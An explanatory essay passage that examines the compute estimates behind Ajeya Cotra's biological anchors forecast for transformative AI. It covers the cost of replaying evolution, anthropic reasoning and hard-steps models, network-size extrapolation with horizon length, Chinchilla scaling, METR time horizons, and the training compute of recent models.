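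Cotra also acknowledged that the available training methods might always get stuck on poor solutions, even if a good one existed. She saw no strong reason to expect this, because simple versions of those methods had already produced models with a wide variety of useful abilities, including language. Language models' progress since then makes her view more plausible, but it does not show that the same methods can produce the remaining abilities. No correction to 10^41 can account for Lin's objection, because extra compute would not help a search that excludes every solution.

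### What the compute would not supply

Even if 10^41 FLOP is enough in principle, a company with that much compute would still have to build the environments, which Cotra's 90 per cent estimate takes for granted. It would also need a fitness test to decide which networks to keep. In nature, the test was whether an animal left surviving descendants, and nobody had to design it. Shulman and Bostrom suggested a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, but engineers would have to create a series that led from a worm's abilities to a person's. If a network could pass a test by a trick, selection would favour networks that used the trick.

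Engineers would probably also make mistakes in their first attempts at such a search, and a budget of 10^41 FLOP covers only one complete replay. Small trials could reveal some of these mistakes in advance, but others might appear only after the simulated animals had become fairly intelligent.

The total also does not measure how long the search would take. Each generation has to live before the next can begin, so adding processors does not shorten the sequence of generations. Replaying a billion years in one year leaves a nanosecond of real time for each simulated second, enough for one tick of a processor that runs at a billion ticks per second. A typical neuron simulation updates each cell about a thousand times per simulated second. Even at one update per tick, the replay would take about a thousand years, unless the animals' lives could be shortened or most of the generations skipped.

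## Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would be enough to replay animal evolution once. That is an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI only if a replay would probably produce human-level intelligence, and evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

Shulman and Bostrom compared two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life end up with minds like ours. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces one. People can't choose between these by pointing out that intelligence evolved on Earth, because of the observation selection effect. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000.

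### Paying for more than one attempt

Suppose each rerun takes 10^41 FLOP and succeeds with probability p. On average, engineers will need 1/p attempts:

expected training compute = 10^41 FLOP ÷ p

If one rerun of evolution in ten succeeds, engineers would need an average of 10^42 FLOP to get one success. If one in a thousand succeeds, they would need 10^44. At one in 10^1000, they would need 10^1041, which is too high to be a useful ceiling. When the chance of success is small, engineers would need about 2.3 times the average number of reruns to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

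A more efficient search could make up for poor odds. Natural selection was wasteful, and if engineers could rerun it with a thousandth of the computation, 10^41 FLOP would be enough for a thousand attempts. At odds of one in a thousand, those attempts would produce one success on average.

Engineers can also reduce the compute needed by saving a copy of the simulated world after each unlikely step. Suppose human intelligence depends on three such steps in a fixed order, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given rerun. All three will happen in only one rerun in 10^9, so starting from scratch each time takes about 10^9 full reruns, or 10^50 FLOP. With saved copies, the engineers need about 1,000 attempts at each step, or 3,000 partial reruns in all. If each partial rerun covers a third of the history, the total is 10^44 FLOP, a million times less.

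This works only if the engineers can recognise each success. They could test simulated animals for a new ability, such as learning from experience, but a feature that becomes useful only much later would be harder to spot. For example, Shulman and Bostrom suggested that some early nervous systems might be easier than others to develop into human-level minds, yet whichever kind appeared first could fill the available niches and keep the rest from evolving. If one kind in a thousand had this potential and no test could identify it, the engineers would have to continue all thousand simulations. Saving also does not improve the odds of a single, extremely unlikely step.

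### Reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) developed a theory of how to reason from evidence filtered by a selection effect. He and Shulman later used a coin toss to explain the main disagreement.

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this but can't see the other rooms. Then you learn that you are in one of the first ten.

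| Rule | Odds before you learn your room | Odds after you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone in your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. You are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms after heads but have only a 1 per cent chance of being in one after tails, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. If your reference class included only people who had learned that they were in the first ten rooms, the odds would stay even.

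Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely, and learning your room number then cancels that advantage.

The two rules give very different results for evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling makes our existence uninformative about how hard evolution is, because all such beings come from planets where evolution produced them. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence for easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that under this rule, someone whose other evidence makes hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable than easy evolution should still bet ten billion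 dollars against a cent that evolution isn't hard.

Self-indication favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but what we observe counts against the easiest cases. We evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would arise so late, and an earlier one might have colonised the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which would raise the ceiling on the compute needed by a similar factor.

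Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. More strangely, the rule also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows how far such reasoning can go. Its example is Alice, a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She uses a related rule, updating her beliefs only on the probability that someone with her exact memories exists somewhere. If she starts by spreading her belief evenly over the orders of magnitude for the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, she ends up 99.9 per cent sure that the fraction is more than one in a thousand.

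Brewer and colleagues considered this unreasonable and added a self-sampling step, in which Alice is a random pick from whatever observers exist. Her existence then shows only that there is at least one observer. If each of N suitable planets has a chance q of producing observers, the probability of that is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

This is very small only when q is far below 1/N. With a million suitable planets, Alice can rule out chances far below one in a million, but with 10^20 planets, a chance of 10^-20 is still plausible. A rerun that started with neurons would skip the origin of life, so its chance of success could be higher than q but not lower. If that chance were 10^-20, the expected compute would be 10^61 FLOP. In an infinite universe, Alice's existence would not rule out any chance above zero.

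*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) makes a different objection to treating our existence as uninformative. Brandon Carter, the physicist who first made the argument about life, gave the observation of life on Earth a probability of one whether life starts easily or not. The paper argues that this runs into a known problem in the theory of evidence. If we give every fact we already know a probability of one, no known fact can support any theory. This objection is a reason to doubt Carter's assumption, but it doesn't establish self-indication. The dispute remains unsettled, so a forecaster who wants to rely on the ceiling needs evidence that also holds up under self-sampling.

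### Intelligence in other animals

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them evolved twice, or in animals outside our line. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar abilities separately, is therefore evidence that those abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

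Shulman and Bostrom illustrated this with echolocation, which humans didn't need in order to evolve. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers like us, and we start by thinking the two figures equally likely. Finding echolocation on Earth then makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one.

Octopuses are an example of convergence, because their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Relative to body size, octopuses have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, use tools and communicate by sight. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our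 line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

A rerun that began with simple nervous systems would therefore probably produce animals with good memories and flexible learning. However, the animals on Earth with these abilities all inherited nervous systems that had evolved only once, and perhaps other lucky features. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many groups and have very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, inherited from an early common ancestor.

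Birds and mammals descend from a lizardlike animal that lived 320 million years ago. Biologists had not known whether this animal already had the complex circuits that support intelligence or whether they evolved later in each group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025), studies of bird brains published in *Science* in February 2025 gave the best evidence yet that the circuits evolved separately.

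One of the studies catalogued cell types in the bird brain by the hundreds of genes each type uses and compared them with those of mammals and reptiles. Inhibitory neurons quieten other cells, and AlphaGalileo's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* reports that birds have kept most of the ones found in all other vertebrates. But the excitatory neurons that carry information through the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex, have evolved differently in birds. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* adds that only a few cell types closely resemble mammalian ones, such as those in the deep layers of the cortex.

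A crow's intelligence therefore doesn't seem to depend on a complete circuit shared with mammals, so circuits that support intelligence evolved in at least two ways. This makes it less likely that complex brains required an extraordinary accident in the mammalian line. The studies can't rule out luck before the bird and mammal lines split, because both lines inherited what had evolved by then.

It is also unclear whether a crow's or an octopus's brain could evolve into a human-level one. Chess programs beat every human player, but programmers cannot easily adapt the programs' methods to other tasks, and animal brains might have similar hidden limits. No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the final steps are hard, because people drove many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that a second tool-making species would need.

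In a slide presentation, Shulman described three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. Or the step from crow-like or chimpanzee-like abilities to human ones may be hard. Or the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we see such a brain in our own history because only planets that had one produced observers. If the third possibility is true, engineers might not need the same luck, because living animals would have inherited the design and engineers could try to copy it.

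### How many hard steps there can have been

Carter argued in 1983, from the timing of evolution, that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. By the dates Shulman and Bostrom used, intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about 5 billion years, that time would match the planet's habitable lifetime only by coincidence. If it usually took much longer, the few civilisations that evolved would still have done so before their planets became uninhabitable, and many would have done so fairly late, as ours did.

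He attributed the long delay to a few necessary "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with five combination locks that take, on average, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open by trial and error. Suppose each person has an hour to open all five, and we hear only from those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Anyone who succeeded must have been lucky with the hard locks, so their times no longer show how hard each one was. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would have opened in about the same time.

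The times do show roughly how many hard locks there were, because the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to t^n. Among planets that produce intelligence before they become uninhabitable, the share that have done so by time t is:

(t ÷ habitable lifetime)^n

Life on Earth has used about four-fifths of the planet's habitable lifetime if a little over a billion years remain, which gives:

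| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom were also confident that our ancestors went through no more than one hard step after splitting from the chimpanzee line about 6 million years ago. A small number of hard steps is encouraging for engineers who can save their progress, because they would have only a few long searches to make.

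However, the table limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so even a single step could have odds of one in 10^20. The timing also can't rule out a hard step in the very recent past, because observers whose existence depended on that step would find themselves living soon after it.

Some kinds of luck cannot be detected from the timing of evolutionary events. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) calls a step "try-once" if it succeeds or fails with no second chance, as when life on a planet dies out unless it makes a particular advance within a limited period. Adding such steps makes intelligence rarer without changing when it tends to appear. The same paper notes that biologists have used the hard-steps formula since 1953 to model cancer, where data have confirmed the predicted pattern. That supports the mathematics but does not show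 that the history of life followed the same process.

The timing of the hard steps matters for the ceiling. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals, and *Homo sapiens*. All but the last came before nervous systems. Cotra's count starts with the first neurons, and engineers who can simulate neurons do not have to repeat anything earlier.

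Disputes about the origin of life therefore have little effect on the ceiling. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) gives odds of 8.7 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like ours, if chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago are signs of life. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) counters that an early start is not generally evidence that life begins easily, because observers may have time to evolve only where life starts early. Whichever is right, engineers would still have to get from a simple nervous system to a human one.

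### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues proposed that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had seen no particular reason for intelligence to arrive so late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues argued that it arrived late because the Earth's early atmosphere could not support animals like us. People who live permanently at high altitude show that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. An open fire needs even more oxygen, about 88 per cent of today's level.

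They also questioned whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Early examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first group to evolve a trait may have kept others from doing the same. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned free-living bacteria into structures for photosynthesis, but then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, scientists would probably never have discovered them. Human-like intelligence may also have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals.

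Mills and colleagues' paper appeared in *Science Advances* on 14 February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*. They did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that the environmental changes were also likely, and they argued that oxygen would eventually rise once photosynthesis had evolved. If they are right, a rerun of evolution would have good odds of producing intelligent life, and engineers could supply the oxygen from the start or leave it out of the simulation.

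Their dates also tighten the limit on how many hard steps had to wait for oxygen. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, less than a third of it has passed. By the same formula, 29 per cent of successful planets would finish this early with one such step, 8 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three.

In a reply on his blog, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson maintained that roughly three to nine hard steps explain the main facts reasonably well. He accepted that there could be fewer if conditions were unsuitable for part of the time. The two sides are therefore fairly close on the number of hard steps, but even one very unlikely step after the first neurons would raise the ceiling on the compute needed.

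### Language as a possible last hard step

Several writers still conclude that intelligence is rare. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter described the view that intelligence would be very rare even if simple life starts easily, because one or more hard steps must follow before intelligence can appear. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, proposed that the main obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needed a code, a way of interpreting it and feedback to keep the two working together, and all three had to appear at about the same time because none was much use alone. Using game theory, they argued that only a narrow evolutionary path may lead through such a transition, and that only a small fraction of life may ever reach a technological society.

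They present this as a conjecture. It affects the ceiling through language, because a rerun that starts with neurons can skip the origin of the genetic code but would still have to evolve language. Human language has no known parallel in other lineages, and it arose recently enough that the timing evidence allows it to be a hard step.

Even so, engineers with a saved population of ape-like animals might be able to repeat the last stage of evolution many times. Ten million animals with brains as powerful as ours would together perform 10^22 FLOP/s, so simulating them for 6 million years would take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, not counting other species and the environment. 10^41 FLOP would therefore be enough for about 50,000 attempts. If each attempt had a one in 50,000 chance of success, the original replay and the repeated last stage would together take about 2 × 10^41 FLOP on average. If the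 chance was one in a billion, the last stage alone would take about 2 × 10^45 FLOP. Engineers could avoid that search by teaching the simulated animals a human language, but natural selection's success would then no longer be evidence that their method would work.

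## Extrapolating from a network the size of a brain

Unlike the lifetime and evolution counts, the network method takes little from biology except the brain's speed. Cotra, who relied on it more than on any other method, imagined an artificial neural network somewhat faster than a brain and similar in design to the networks of 2020. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much experience it would need:

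training compute = F × H × K × P^a

- F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second, which for a reader is three or four words.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience behind each useful training signal.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and a are the scaling constant and the scaling exponent. K × P^a is the number of training signals that a network with P parameters needs.

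H multiplied by K × P^a gives the total experience in seconds, and F converts those seconds into operations.

### The size of the network

Cotra centred F on 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thought engineers' designs were somewhat less efficient than nature's. To estimate the number of parameters from F, she needed to know how many operations each parameter takes part in every time the network processes an input. In common designs, the number is between 1 and 100.

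She expected 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to be enough. The average synapse passes on a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and human reactions take 100 to 250 milliseconds. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a network with F = 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She chose about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in a brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

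The ratio reflects how engineers usually design networks, and they can depart from it. For example, GShard, a 2020 model, used only a small fraction of its parameters for each input.

### A worked example

With a = 0.8, P^a is about 3.8 × 10^11. Elsewhere in her report Cotra used K = 1,700, which makes 6.5 × 10^14 training signals. If each one takes 32 seconds of experience, the network needs 2 × 10^16 seconds, or about 660 million years, and the training run takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Changing only the horizon gives the other two cases:

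| Case | Range of H | Middle value | Formula with K = 1,700 | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Her report lists 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but the one-year median she gives for that range requires a lower end of 1.7 weeks.

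The formula's result is 20 times her median in the short-horizon case and twice her median in the long-horizon case. She drew every input, including K and a, from a probability distribution, so her medians need not equal the product of the central values. With single values, K would have to be about 80 to reproduce the short-horizon median. This discrepancy matters much less than the choice of horizon, since the long horizon gives a result a million times larger than the short one.

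### Why the horizon could be seconds or years

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of H as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given confidence whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H can be large because the results of actions are delayed, feedback is rare or noisy, luck affects how actions turn out, or rare situations matter a great deal.

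She thought short-horizon training could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of economically valuable work. A customer-service model, for example, could learn to predict general text, then call transcripts, then supervisors' ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, so H would probably be shorter than the call.

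Her argument for a horizon of years was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand, so she thought they would have to rely on meta-learning, in which training produces a model with its own internal way of learning. Natural selection seems to have improved animals' ability to learn over generations that each lasted months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two nearly identical models learns better.

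Cotra also described ways to avoid long horizons. A supervisor can reward a good decision immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before it affects their health. A model can make a difficult decision through many short steps of reasoning and then learn to reproduce the conclusion directly. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI Five trained with a horizon of about two minutes but beat people at Dota 2, where a game lasts about 20 minutes. Its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra thought such methods would take time to develop and so were more likely to reduce H to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

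A real training run would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training signals takes one second, the same share of the remainder takes ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, but 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent, which would take about 150,000 times as much compute.

### Experiments on horizon length

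Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether a longer horizon requires proportionally more training. They trained programs on the simple task of labelling handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct answer. They lengthened the horizon, to as many as 256 steps, by making the learning algorithm treat each reward as possibly due to any of the actions over a longer stretch. They then measured how much practice a program needed to get 99 per cent right.

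The amount of practice was roughly the sum of two parts:

practice = A + B × horizon

A is the amount of practice the task needs even when feedback is immediate, and B × horizon is the extra practice needed to work out which action earned the reward. If A is a thousand times B, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 raises the total by only about 10 per cent. Doubling the horizon doubles the compute only once A is negligible compared with B × horizon, and Hilton and colleagues did not know whether that happens in any realistic task.

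The experiment supports the general form of Cotra's formula, since a longer horizon mostly shifted the scaling law without changing its exponent. But each digit was unrelated to the one before, so the programs never had to explore or plan, which is much of what makes long tasks hard. The same experimenters found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. Horizon length is a plausible cause of that difference, but they did not show that it was the cause.

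Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that forecasters cannot in practice use horizon length to estimate training compute. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second and running a company gives it after months or years, so applying the formula directly would imply that the second task takes up to 10^8 times as much compute to learn. But people who learn to run companies get most of their feedback much sooner, and so could a model that trained on easier tasks first. Nobody knows how to divide a long task into short parts or how much each part matters. Epoch suggested leaning towards shorter horizons, because researchers had already converted many long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

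Some tasks may not follow a scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws to small training runs and checked whether they predicted larger ones. The laws failed to predict average score but did predict a rating similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. The study argues against scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. This is a particular problem for the long-horizon case, which relies on such a law for years-long tasks that nobody has trained a model on.

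### How much data a larger network needs

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 means that a network ten times as large needs about six times as many training signals. Research from DeepMind in 2022 implies a higher exponent of 1 for language models. According to the abstract shared by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the researchers trained over 400 models and found that, to make the best use of their compute, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

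Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times as many training signals as in the worked example. This would raise the short-horizon result from 2 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Hilton made a similar calculation in a comment on the post and estimated the increase at tenfold for a model 100,000 times as large as those of 2022.

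The estimate went up because of a discovery that made training more efficient. As nostalgebraist explained, the brain's speed fixes the size of Cotra's network, so the method does not allow for a smaller network that performs equally well with more data. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a forecaster should lower the number of parameters to account for the discovery. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how far to lower it, since the original number came from the brain and not from a measure of performance. nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra's distribution for the exponent already put substantial probability on values of 1 and above, so the change to her forecast should be modest.

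The exponent is also hard to measure. DeepMind's result replaced an earlier OpenAI result that implied an exponent of about 0.37. Hilton and colleagues ran experiments that implied values from about 0.25 to 1.5, but they warned against taking these figures literally and thought the true value might be 1 everywhere. Going from GPT-3's size to Cotra's network multiplies the data needed by 16 at an exponent of 0.37, by 390 at 0.8, by 1,700 at 1 and by about 70,000 at 1.5.

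Developers do not always follow the most efficient ratio either, so the amount of data is partly a choice. Meta used more than 200 tokens per parameter to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. This took more compute than training a larger model to the same performance would have, but the smaller model takes less compute to run.

### METR's time horizon is a different quantity

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure with a confusingly similar name. METR researcher David Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR first times people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take. The tasks range from a few seconds to eight or ten hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

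METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). The model usually works much faster than a person. The figure does not mean that it can work alone for nearly five hours, or that it needed five hours of experience for each training signal.

METR's horizon measures what a trained model can do, while H is an assumption about how a model learns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats METR's horizon as a result of training compute and better algorithms, whereas Cotra's formula uses H as one of the inputs for calculating training compute.

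Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective conflated the length of the tasks a model can do with the time between its training signals. It argued that METR's results had ruled out Cotra's short-horizon case, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving through tasks that take hours. But her short-horizon case concerns a model that gets a training signal every few seconds or minutes, and such a model might be able to carry out a project lasting months. Only a model that fell short of transformative AI after a training run of about 10^31 FLOP, in 2020 terms, would count against that case.

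METR's results may even support the short-horizon case. AI Futures Project guessed that perhaps 90 per cent of training consisted of predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost at once. If models trained mainly in this way can do tasks that take people hours, short-horizon skills carry over to longer tasks better than Cotra could be sure of in 2020. But companies have also begun to train models by rewarding the results of longer tasks, so the ability may come partly from that training. METR suggested that it might explain the faster growth since 2024.

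### A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes

The genome variant keeps F at 10^16 but reduces P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller set than all possible large brains. She assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, averaging about 5, and got a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That is about 30,000 times less than the long-horizon median, even though the average horizon is longer.

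On one reading, engineers would have to design a network in which each parameter controls about 400,000 times as many operations as in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted they could do this soon. They would need to understand how genes build a brain or invent an equally good method, and ordinary training methods might not work on such a design. If designing anything close to such a network were easy, researchers would already have done it to save compute.

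She found a second reading more plausible, in which engineers train an ordinary large network, mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome indicates how much the network has to learn from experience lasting years.

Cotra tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and running at 10^11 FLOP per second. By her scaling law, training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

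The mouse genome is about the same size as the human one. She calculated that if genome size determined the cost, the training would need 7.5 × 10^8 signals of an hour each and cost $2.25 million. (Her inputs multiply to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or $2.7 million.) Researchers could easily have afforded that, yet in 2020 no model could learn a complex new game from a few minutes of experience. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome variant.

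However, she calculated the two costs with different rules. Her scaling law requires about 22 training signals per parameter for the ordinary network, but she assumed one per parameter for the genome version. Under the same scaling law, the genome version would cost about $77 million. It has only a quarter as many parameters as the ordinary network, so applying any rule with an exponent of 0.8 to both makes their costs differ by a factor of three. The absence of game-learning models in 2020 therefore gave little reason to favor one hypothesis over the other.

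The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures a similar ability by giving AI systems unfamiliar interactive games. Success at these games would show that the failure in 2020 was temporary, but not whether too little compute or poor methods caused it. It would support the genome variant only if the ability came from about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters or from a training run costing a few million dollars.

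### Dewey's version of the calculation

Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) used many of the same inputs to answer the slightly different question of how large a network would have to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. At 10 operations per parameter, this corresponds to 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

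Dewey then assumed that a brain gets the best performance possible for its size on every task. An artificial network that balances size and data efficiently would need to be about twice as large to match it, or 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters. Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^14 is near the middle of this range, which is unsurprising because Dewey and Cotra both relied on Carlsmith.

He called the range an upper bound, since most tasks use only part of the brain and small models already match people on some of them. But the bound limits the size of the network only if an artificial network can do as much with each operation as a brain does. It also sets no useful limit on training compute. Dewey estimated that such networks would need between 10^12 and 10^26 pieces of training data, depending on the task. He approximated training compute by multiplying parameters by data, which gives a range of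 about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^42 FLOP, from roughly the lifetime count to beyond the evolution count.

Dewey compared the requirements with the compute a large project might afford within 20 to 50 years. He expected budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion to buy 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP, and concluded that such a project would have a reasonable chance of matching people on all tasks except those hardest to train. In 2022 he added that he had not checked how Chinchilla affected his estimates.

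### A conditional best guess

The network method's estimate depends on several assumptions. A network of ordinary design with roughly the brain's computing speed must be about what the task requires. The amount of data it needs must grow with network size as it does in much smaller networks, and training signals must arrive at the assumed interval, called the horizon. With a horizon of about half a minute, Cotra estimates that 10^31 FLOP has about an even chance of being enough with 2020 methods.

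This extrapolation doesn't set a lower limit on compute, because a smaller network might do the same work, and Chinchilla showed that developers had been making networks larger than necessary. It doesn't set an upper limit either, because a network of this size may lack something the brain has, in which case more data would not help, or its feedback may be sparser than the forecaster assumed.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast as a whole as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Any such bound must rest on something other than the network calculation, such as the argument that engineers can search as well as evolution did.

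Epoch AI's Direct Approach is another attempt to derive a bound from scaling laws. It starts from how language models' predictions improve with compute, so it does not need to assume a network the size of a brain. It still assumes that the scaling laws hold far beyond the models used to fit them, and that better predictions of human work eventually make a model able to do that work.

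## Comparing the estimates with models already trained

AI companies have trained models with far more compute than the lifetime method's 10^24 FLOP, and their largest runs may be close to the lowest of the network method's main estimates. The abilities of these models are therefore a partial test of the forecasts.

### Training compute of real models

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, based on about six operations per parameter for each token, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Some writers round this down to 10^23. Companies publish less about their newer models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of these models from the number of chips and the length of the run when possible, and otherwise from benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

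| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. No reliable public figure exists for the total training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

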